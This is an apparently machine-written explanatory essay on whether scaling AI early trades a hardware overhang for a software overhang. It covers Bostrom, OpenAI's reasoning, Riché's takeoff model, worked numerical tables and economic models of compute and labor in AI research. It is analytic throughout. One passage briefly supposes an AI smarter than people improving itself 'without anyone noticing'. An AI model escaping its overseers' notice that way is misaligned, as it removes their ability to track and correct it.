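# Whether scaling AI early builds a software overhang while it shrinks the hardware overhang

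## Hardware overhang, software overhang and the case for scaling early

A hardware overhang is computing power that exists or could quickly be bought, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The term is used in the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. If there is a lot of spare hardware when takeoff begins, developers can use it for the new systems at once, and capability may rise very quickly. Some people in the field, including OpenAI's leadership, have concluded that it is safer to build and use large amounts of computing power early, so that little of it is spare when takeoff begins.

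One objection to this is that researchers need computing power (usually shortened to "compute") to find better ways of training AI, as well as to train and run the resulting systems. Early scaling could therefore reduce the hardware overhang and still leave a larger or faster jump to come from better algorithms and data. The objection is rather hard to assess, partly because "compute" and "overhang" can each refer to several things.

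### What compute is for, and how software multiplies it

AI companies use their chips for three things. Researchers run experiments, from small trials of a new idea to large runs that check whether the idea still works at scale. Engineers do the final training runs that produce the models the company releases. The company also runs its finished models for customers and its own staff.

Final training runs can account for a small share of what an AI company spends on research and development compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for GPT-4.5 and the other models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data generation and other development work. These figures cover one company in one year, and only part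 of the remaining $4.5 billion was spent on testing research ideas. Still, they show why counting only final runs can be misleading. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

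The distinction between the uses also changes over time. Once AI systems do research themselves, running a model becomes a research input too, because it supplies labor to go with the evidence from experiments.

A trained model's capability depends on both hardware and software. Software here means everything that improves results on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* lists neural network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Researchers combine hardware and software in a single measure, effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

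Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. Two years later, its researchers can reach the same capability with 20 units, so their software is five times as efficient. The company can also now afford a run of 300 units. That run has an effective compute of 5 × 300 = 1,500 units, so it should do about as well as the old methods would have done with fifteen times the original compute.

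Effective compute is a useful measure for thinking about takeoff because it treats hardware and software as interchangeable. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff appears in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, guessed that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI that could readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. A developer could close such a gap with more chips, better methods, or any mixture of the two.

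A software overhang, the counterpart of a hardware overhang, consists of the improvements in algorithms and data that people have yet to find or apply at a given moment. Its size is the factor by which those improvements would raise effective compute on the same hardware. If they would make every chip as useful as a hundred of today's, the software overhang is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Nobody can count undiscovered ideas the way they can count idle chips, so any figure for a software overhang is a judgement. That judgement matters a great deal if AI researchers can keep accelerating software progress while hardware stays fixed, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that such an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into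 less than one.

### From Bostrom to OpenAI

The idea that spare hardware makes takeoff abrupt is older than today's language models. In a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued that the speed of takeoff depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. Few machines will be left to run extra copies, so the supply of chips will at first limit growth. If software arrives last, chips will have kept improving for years after they could have supported such an AI, and whoever finds the missing idea can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Takeoff should therefore start more gradually if human-level AI arrives early than if it arrives late. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser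 and Bostrom (2014) called the late case a "computing overhang", in which AIs copy themselves across cheap hardware and soon outnumber people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance. A million dollars could scale up a system that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, whereas a system that already fills a supercomputer is far more expensive to enlarge. Bostrom concluded that rapid progress in hardware makes a fast takeoff more likely, because hardware then improves faster than programmers can exploit it. The book also describes software counterparts. A "content overhang" is existing material, such as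 the text of the Internet, that a system could use once it was able to digest it. Bostrom considered an "algorithm overhang", a set of ready-made improvements, possible but perhaps less likely.

Some of Bostrom's early readers doubted that such reserves would last. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, one objection was that a project able to profit from cheap hardware would have bought it long before its AI reached human level, and that a system approaching that level would already have read most of the Internet. The second point has held up well, since developers now train language models on large amounts of Internet text. The first amounts to a prediction that competition will keep the hardware overhang small without anyone planning it.

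OpenAI applied the idea to strategy. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, favors a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, Altman wrote, many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff was the safest. Short timelines seemed more amenable to coordination and more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*).

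Altman did not spell out the reasoning. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders who were not fully convinced by it tried to make the strongest case for it they could. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar attempt in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because safety researchers, governments and the public have time to respond to one level of capability before the next arrives.
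2. A large reserve of compute makes takeoff faster, since a developer with a promising system can multiply the hardware behind it at short notice.
3. Developers who already use nearly all the compute they can get have no such reserve. They must wait for chips and money, and both come slowly and in plain sight. In Alexander's example, a company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to find $1 billion.
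4. The reserve is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. Advances in computing or a sudden inflow of capital could enlarge it, and so could a moratorium on large training runs.
5. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on the powerful systems themselves and lawmakers tend to act on what they have already seen. It is therefore worth giving up some months now to gain some later.

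The case depends heavily on the last two steps. People who have reconstructed it sympathetically concede that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, and they defend haste only because they doubt that a long wait would end in a slow takeoff. One reader of their post guessed that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, in which case a pause gains six months now and loses about three later. On those numbers, haste is better only if the later months are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones. Alexander doubted that they are, because the safety researchers he had talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models.

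Sandberg and Shulman's argument also does not fully support OpenAI's case, because their claim was conditional. If software turns out to be easy, AI will come early and start gently. It does not follow that hurrying makes the start gentle, because hurrying does not change how hard the software is. A company that hurries can change how much of the available hardware is in use when the software arrives. For that reason, a commenter on the quoted passage wanted to distinguish a ten-year timeline in which people work on AGI throughout from one in which they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. The overhang argument is strong against stopping but much weaker against steady work at a moderate pace.

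Companies reduce the hardware overhang when they rent existing chips and fill them with training runs. If they order new factories and data centers instead, they add to the world's stock of hardware, which is what Bostrom worried about, and the overhang shrinks only if the most capable AI takes up the new capacity as fast as it appears. Altman's later efforts to expand chip production drew criticism for this reason. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Spending on that scale uses up much of the slack that existed in 2023, but it also pays for more hardware to be built.

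### Four things people call an overhang

Readers disagreed about what Altman's sentence meant, and the literature contains at least four possible meanings. The most literal is idle chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for machines that owners could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Another is unspent money, where the chips are on the market but developers have not yet bought them. One puzzled commenter pointed out that on this reading the overhang in 2023 was large, because companies could have spent far more. AGI in the near future would then have arrived in the middle of an overhang rather than at the end of one. Both meanings count as hardware overhang in the sense defined above.

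In a third usage, "overhang" refers to the computing power available to run a model once it has been trained. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it can then run a great many copies. Scaling early does not remove this kind of overhang and may enlarge it, since bigger training runs need bigger clusters.

The fourth is room for better algorithms, which is the software overhang. The wiki entry *Computing overhang* comes close to this sense when it notes that brute-force extensions of existing techniques are probably not the best use of available computing power, and that evolution is unlikely to have given the human brain the most efficient algorithms for AI. Someone who says that early scaling "reduces the overhang" may be right about idle chips and unspent money without addressing the copies or the algorithms.

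### Two objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider the race to build smarter AI suicidal, reject the argument for scaling early no matter how much of the available hardware is already in use. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* they argue that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The step from chimpanzee to human was gradual for those going through it but too quick for other animals to adapt to. An AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find new algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand much faster successors could soon follow. Their case rests mainly on how intelligence behaves near a threshold, and would stand even if early scaling had no effect on research before that point.

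The objection about research is narrower because it covers only the direct path from chips to experiments to better methods, and not the investors and talent that early scaling also attracts. Evidence can bear on each of its three claims separately.

1. *More undiscovered software improvement remains when takeoff starts.* If takeoff begins at a certain level of effective compute, a developer with more hardware gets there with less refined software. The improvements that a hardware-poor developer would have needed beforehand are still waiting.
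2. *Developers use up what remains faster.* More compute at the start of takeoff means more experiments, and more copies of the AI systems that design them. The same stock of improvements may then take months to exhaust instead of years. How far this goes depends on how much a shortage of experiments really holds research back.
3. *Larger compute opens improvements that did not exist at smaller scale.* Some changes in method help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports of many past improvements in language model training. More hardware would then add to the stock of possible improvements as well as helping researchers to work through it.

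In Alexander's reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, early work shrinks the software overhang rather than building it up, and shrinks the hardware overhang too. He supposed that a lot of AI research now would find the easy improvements and bring algorithms closer to the best possible, so that only compute, which grows slowly, would limit later progress. If little research were done now, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find the neglected improvements itself and improve rapidly without anyone noticing.

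Both accounts are coherent, and they differ mainly over rates. Extra hardware brings the start of takeoff closer, which leaves less time for software progress, but it also speeds up that progress in the time left. The faster experiments lead to better methods, the more plausible it is that extra hardware speeds up software progress, and the harder it is to argue that scaling early builds a software overhang, because the same experiments would have been using up the stock of undiscovered improvements all along.

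## The arithmetic of trading one overhang for another

The objection's first claim is that a developer with more hardware reaches takeoff with less refined software. Maxime Riché based a small quantitative model on this idea in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023), a forum post from that year's debate over pausing AI development. Riché had thought that early investment might soften takeoff and started on the model after someone asked why, but the result was the opposite.

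### Riché's model

Capability in the model is the sum of three logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money developers spend on training, hardware efficiency is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and software efficiency is the capability developers get from each unit of computation. Adding the logarithms of these quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so the total is effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). Takeoff starts when the total reaches 36. The same number appears in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where 10^36 floating-point operations (basic steps of computation) is the median estimate of the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

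Riché treated the overhang in each of the three terms as a fixed pool that developers gradually drain. The investment pool holds 4 OOM, so training budgets could eventually grow ten-thousandfold. This unspent money counts as hardware overhang. The hardware-efficiency pool, by contrast, consists of better chips that nobody has yet designed or made. Because the total at takeoff is fixed, every OOM developers draw from one pool is an OOM they don't need to draw from the other two.

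Riché measured takeoff by its maximum speed, in OOM a year. The pools only ever drain, so the maximum comes at the start of takeoff:

speed = the sum, over the three pools, of (initial size × share remaining × rate of use)

The rate of use is the fraction of a pool's remaining contents that developers consume in a given time. Before takeoff, it is 0.37% every tenth of a year. At takeoff, the basic rate jumps a hundredfold, and Riché divides it by a delay specific to each pool. Developers can adopt a new training method much sooner than they can build a supercomputer, which Riché estimates takes 15 months. That delay may now be longer for the largest sites, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Riché treats software as both the largest pool and the one developers empty fastest, so it dominates the sum.

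The software rate has an extra factor, the fourth root of investment, which comes from taking the square root twice. The first square root reflects how developers scale up language models. With a hundred times the budget, they train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and to finish in the same time they need a computer a hundred times as powerful. Each copy of the new model takes ten times as much computing power to run, so after training the new computer can run ten times as many copies as the old computer could of the old model. The second square root reflects diminishing returns. The copies are clones of a single researcher and will duplicate some work, so Riché assumed that a hundred times as many would get only ten times as much done. A hundredfold increase in investment therefore gives ten times as many copies and about three times the rate of software progress.

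Riché compared a baseline with a world in which developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. This raises the peak speed from 25.5 to 28 OOM a year without the fourth-root factor, and from 24 to 52 OOM a year with it.

Trading one overhang for another has little effect by itself. It raises the peak only because software, which developers can use quickly, replaces investment, which they use more slowly. Most of the effect comes from the extra copies, as a rough calculation shows. After ten years at the ordinary rate, developers have used 1.2 of the 4 OOM in the investment pool. At the tripled rate they have used 2.7, so their training budgets are nearly 30 times as large. The fourth root of 30 is about 2.3, which is close to the ratio of 52 to 24. The doubling of peak speed therefore largely follows from an assumption about how much research the extra copies would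 do.

Riché acknowledged that the numbers were loosely chosen. The rates were set so that takeoff starts near 2040, the hundredfold jump is arbitrary, and another constant roughly cancels the fourth-root factor in the baseline. Riché called the speeds "much more illustrative than predictive" and thought the relative increases mattered more, though these also depend on the assumptions. The speed falls as the pools empty, so a peak of 52 OOM a year does not mean a gain of 52 OOM in a year. Raising investment in Davidson's much more detailed takeoff model moved the peak in the same direction, but Riché did not take that as confirmation.

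Riché acknowledged that the number of copies is a weak point. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason at length, try several approaches or work as part of a larger system of agents, but each of these uses more computing power per task, so fewer copies can run at once. Riché saw this as a possible safety measure, because it might be better to reach a given level of research ability in 2029 with ten AI researchers that each need a lot of computing power than in 2030 with ten thousand that each need little. The industry has since moved some way in that direction with reasoning models, which spend time thinking before they answer.

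### When early spending makes no difference

The results above assume that developers can still raise spending when takeoff starts. In Riché's long-timeline case, the investment pool is empty by then whether or not companies spend more now, because strong commercial incentives push training budgets to their limit before takeoff. Spending more now means smaller increases later, and the other pools, the number of copies developers can run, and the peak speed stay the same. The only difference is that capable models exist for longer before takeoff, which gives people more time to study them.

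This leaves out any effect of early spending on research, which Riché conceded was unrealistic. The post alternatively supposes that early spending speeds up hardware and software research equally, so that takeoff comes sooner but with the same mix of the two. This simplifies the model, but there is no particular reason to expect it. If the extra chips helped people find better training methods more than design better chips, takeoff would begin with more of the software already found. Early spending would then leave a smaller software overhang than late spending.

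With short timelines, takeoff begins while budgets are still rising. Developers who have spent more by then have a smaller investment overhang, larger hardware and software overhangs, and more copies to work with, so takeoff is faster. Riché distinguished this from a claim about short timelines in general. If AGI turns out to need little training, computers will be smaller at takeoff, which may well be gentler, whereas shortening timelines by investing more also makes the computers larger. By the same reasoning, a pause can backfire if it mainly delays software research while companies keep buying chips, since takeoff would then begin with larger computers and fewer software improvements already found.

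Davidson, who had given feedback on the post, replied in the comments that the model underestimates the benefits of raising spending quickly because it keeps the investment pool at a constant size. Davidson argued that the important quantity is the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run, and that the room to increase this share was doubling every couple of years as spending on chip production grew. Faster spending now, whether on training runs or on research, gives that room less time to grow. Riché found the point interesting and said they would see whether the model was easy to correct.

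Later figures support Davidson's point and suggest that the doubling time was, if anything, too long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the largest training run had stayed the same size that year, the room for a sudden increase would have tripled as well. But according to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly through longer training rather than more chips.

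Leading AI developers could still expand a good deal by taking over existing chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the top five add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were probably in operation worldwide. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total, so it could have grown roughly sevenfold to tenfold, at most, by taking over every AI chip in the world. That is at most one order of magnitude, compared with the four in Riché's pool. A single training run could grow by more, because a company never devotes all its chips to one run.

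This room for faster growth could disappear fairly soon. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the total, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total. Riché's long-timeline case may therefore describe a takeoff in the 2030s reasonably well. But if takeoff comes before then, the amount of early spending does change the mix of hardware and software at the start.

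### A worked example

Riché's comparison speeds up investment before takeoff but leaves the pace of software research unchanged. This is an odd assumption, because the objection to early scaling is based on the idea that compute speeds up research. A simpler calculation makes it possible to vary the pace of research.

Suppose takeoff requires another 12 OOM of effective compute. Hardware adds 0.6 OOM a year and software adds 0.5, for a total of 1.1. Takeoff then begins after 10.9 years, and software has supplied 5.5 of the 12 OOM. Now suppose developers double hardware growth to 1.2 OOM a year. Software's contribution by takeoff then depends on how software progress responds to the faster hardware growth.

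If software progress does not respond to faster hardware growth, the total grows by 1.7 OOM a year and takeoff begins after 7.1 years. Software has then supplied only 3.5 OOM because it has had less time. If software progress doubles along with hardware, takeoff begins in half the original time and software has supplied 5.5 OOM, as before. If 70% of software progress scales with hardware growth and the rest continues as before, software adds 0.85 OOM a year and has supplied 5.0 OOM by takeoff. The table gives rounded figures.

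| Growth of hardware and response of software | Software growth (OOM a year) | Years to takeoff | Supplied by hardware (OOM) | Supplied by software (OOM) | Extra software overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware at 0.6 OOM a year | 0.5 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 5.5 | none |
| Hardware at 1.2, software does not respond | 0.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 OOM (about 84-fold) |
| Hardware at 1.2, 70% of software growth responds | 0.85 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 OOM (about 3-fold) |
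| Hardware at 1.2, all of software growth responds | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | none |

The more strongly compute drives software progress, the less extra software overhang early scaling leaves. At the original combined pace of 1.1 OOM a year, the extra overhang equals 21 months of progress if software progress does not respond to compute, and about five months if 70% of it does. Software's contribution depends on the ratio between the two growth rates, so if software sped up by a larger factor than hardware, early scaling would shrink the software overhang. Alexander's reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning works only if something like this happens.

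Full response may sound like an extreme case, but it follows from a simple and fairly common kind of growth model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the rate of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the level of algorithms, E is the compute that developers devote to research on them, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which varies with E^λ/A^β. For this to hold steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Algorithms must therefore grow λ/β times as fast as research compute. If the growth of research compute doubles for good, the growth of algorithms eventually doubles too. The larger β is, the more quickly new ideas become hard to find, and the less progress a given growth in compute supports, but the proportion between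 the two stays the same.

This result depends on leaving researchers' labor out of the model. Whitfill and colleagues omit it because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and because this simplifies the model, and they note that the omission rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If labor also matters and does not grow faster when companies buy more chips, part of software progress will not respond to those purchases, and the true result lies between the table's bottom row and the row in which software does not respond.

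The growth rates in the example are round numbers, and current estimates are higher. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOM. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, or 1 OOM, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With hardware starting at 0.7 OOM a year and software anywhere in that interval, doubling hardware growth leaves an extra software overhang of 1.5 to 2.1 OOM if software does not respond, and 0.4 to 0.5 OOM if 70% of it responds. The extra overhang is therefore affected much more by how far software progress depends on compute than by how fast it is.

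In each row, early scaling adds as much to the hardware in use at takeoff as it adds to the software overhang. If the stock of chips were fixed, the hardware overhang would therefore shrink by as much as the software overhang grew. But Davidson points out that the stock is growing. If it doubles every two years regardless of early scaling, each year by which takeoff comes sooner also prevents about 0.15 OOM of unused hardware from building up. With a 70% response, takeoff comes five years sooner, which prevents almost 0.8 OOM. The combined overhang is then smaller than it would have been, although more of what remains is software, which developers can use sooner. None of this applies if companies scale up by having more chips made, because the stock then grows faster too.

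### How the simplifications affect the result

Steady growth is probably the least realistic feature of the example. Nobody could double the growth rate of hardware and sustain it for seven years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up the slack in the world's chip supply, even continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require their annual capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In practice, early scaling is more likely to be a burst. If hardware grows at the doubled rate for two years and then returns to 0.6 OOM a year, the extra software overhang is about 0.5 OOM if software growth doesn't respond during the burst, and less than 0.2 OOM if 70% of it does.

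Lags have the opposite effect. New chips take time to produce better training methods, because researchers have to think of experiments, run them and build the results into the next large model. If software progress doubles along with hardware, but only after two years, it will have supplied 4.9 OOM by takeoff instead of 5.5. Even a full response would then leave some extra software overhang, and a given lag matters more when takeoff is closer.

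The example also treats the stock of possible software improvements as fixed. It gives the increase in what would be left, but not how large that increase is relative to what would have been left anyway. If software could ultimately supply 8 OOM, developers would normally have 2.5 left at takeoff, so an extra 1.9 would be a large addition, but it would make little difference if software could supply 25. Estimates of how much software improvement remains are very uncertain. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely, at about 20%, that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than ten years of AI progress into less than one, and part of the difficulty is judging how far software could improve before progress fizzles out. Assuming a fixed stock also excludes the possibility that larger computers make new kinds of improvement available, in which case early scaling would increase the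 stock.

### Why more left to find and finding it faster pull apart

The example suggests that the more one of the objection's first two claims (a larger software overhang and faster use of it) holds, the less the other does. Early scaling leaves a lot of software undiscovered if compute helps research little, but then the additional chips won't help much in discovering it. If compute helps research a lot, the chips will greatly speed up discovery, but researchers will already have been using them to find improvements in the years before takeoff.

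Hardware also has to make up for whatever software has not supplied. If software does not respond, takeoff starts with 84 times as much training compute as it otherwise would. Under Riché's fourth-root rule, the additional copies would then make software progress about three times as fast. With a 70% response, takeoff starts with only three times as much compute, and software progress is about 1.3 times as fast. With a full response, takeoff starts with no additional compute, because the same level of hardware has arrived sooner.

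Even then, takeoff may not proceed at the same speed. Software is already improving by 1 OOM a year when takeoff begins, compared with 0.5 in the slower world, so developers start using up the same remaining stock twice as fast. Sustaining that rate depends on hardware continuing to grow as fast. A company that has rushed to buy all the available chips may see its hardware growth slow just as takeoff starts, which would also slow software progress.

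The objection is strongest if compute matters much more after takeoff begins than before. Riché in effect assumed this, since investment in the model has no influence on software progress until takeoff and considerable influence afterwards. The assumption has some basis. Before takeoff, more chips allow more experiments, but the number of skilled people stays about the same. Once AI systems can do the research, the same chips can also run AI researchers. Early scaling could then leave many improvements undiscovered because there are too few people to find them, and later provide the AI labor to find them quickly. That would require labor to have been the main constraint before takeoff, and a sudden abundance of labor to be useful even if experiments remained scarce.

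## Theory of how compute and labor combine in AI research

Economists can study whether AI labor could make up for scarce experiments with the tools they use to study whether extra workers can make up for scarce machines. One formula relates the pace of progress to research effort and to how many of the easy ideas researchers have already used up. Another combines labor and compute into a single measure of research effort. Together, the formulas give the conditions under which early scaling would make takeoff faster.

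### How ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones proposed the first formula in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI research. It can be written as

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of algorithms, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used is the same law with research compute as the only kind of effort. The fraction is research effort divided by difficulty, and β again sets how quickly the difficulty rises. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Riché's assumption that a hundred times as many AI researchers get ten times as much done amounts to a λ of 0.5.

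If research effort stays constant, growth slows as the difficulty rises. AI research could avoid this slowdown because better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the number of copies those chips can run, so labor is proportional to A. If labor is the only input, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next one. When λ is smaller, growth slows toward zero.

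Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would intervene first.

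The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If labor is the only input, a software intelligence explosion requires r above 1. Forethought's best guess for r, based on past progress in AI and other software, is about 1 to 4. Because researchers made that progress while their compute was growing rapidly, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world where hardware stays fixed.

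### Adding compute to the formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make compute a separate input. They use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which economists often apply to labor and machinery:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor, human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimizing company will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about σ percent.

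When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers eventually have to run the experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can replace human researchers, so that L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. The long-run outcome depends on σ.

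- If σ is above 1, the labor term eventually swamps the compute term, and research effort grows in proportion to A. An explosion requires λ > β, as it did without compute.
- If σ equals 1, research effort grows as A^(1−γ), so an explosion requires (1 − γ)λ > β. With equal weights on labor and compute, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort can then never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K. Ideas keep getting harder to find while effort levels off, so progress slows.

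An explosion in the last case would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as more are discovered. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

### How far labor alone can speed up research

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling could be high enough to allow a great deal of progress before it slows. The ceiling is easiest to calculate if K, L and R are each set to 1 at today's levels. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited AI labor could make research at most 32 times faster on today's chips.

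Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* suggests a much lower ceiling. It cites an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. This makes ρ about −0.43 and the ceiling about 5. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6.) The table shows how research effort rises as labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Labor relative to today | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 |
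|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit |

The thousandfold row may be the most relevant to the start of takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

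The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption that compute and labor have equal weights. If companies minimize their costs, the weight on compute should match its share of research spending. A weight of two-thirds would lower the ceilings from 32 to under 8 and from 5 to about 2.6, and a weight of one-third would raise them to 243 and 13.

Epoch AI argued that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) were 0.7, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also noted that programming libraries and, more recently, language models had automated significant parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. But it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and conceded that its evidence was weak. Factories are a poor guide to σ in AI research, because researchers can sometimes reason out an experiment's result instead of running it, while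 factory workers can't replace a machine that way.

### Davidson's case that compute binds late

Davidson replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. These estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, but a software intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show that inputs are easier to substitute, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. AIs doing research might think fast enough to reorganize in days or weeks.

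The economic estimates also cover only adding more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best rather than its median, and their median answer was six times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, agrees that quality differs from quantity but draws a more cautious conclusion. Tadepalli suggests that no number of first-year computer science students would plausibly match one outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore has to take over research tasks fast enough and also become cheaper to run fast enough, and progress on one cannot make up for a lack of progress on the other. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The model assumes that experiment compute is never a bottleneck,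 so a shortage of experiments would reduce that figure.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. Unlimited brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop them as soon as the result was clear and optimize every part of the software. Davidson found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is reasonable, but it is not independent evidence about ρ, because the ceiling and ρ express the same thing.

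There may also be several routes to better AI, and some, such as better scaffolding and perhaps AI-generated training data, need few large experiments. A shortage of compute would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. Davidson concluded that compute may well not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages, and put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. Davidson counted only an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware, as an explosion.

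Whether compute binds "late" depends partly on what counts as slowing down. Davidson argued that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but in the table, research effort already differs threefold between those two values when labor has grown a thousandfold. The two values differ even more in whether progress keeps accelerating. At ρ = 0 (σ = 1) with equal weights, 1% more labor always adds 0.5% to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, it adds only 0.2% once labor has grown a thousandfold, so r would have to be above 5 for progress to keep accelerating, which is higher than Forethought's range. With r within that range, research would be ten times as fast as before takeoff, but it would be slowing down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration of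 this general kind a "growth spurt".

### Greenblatt's reply and the idle stock of compute

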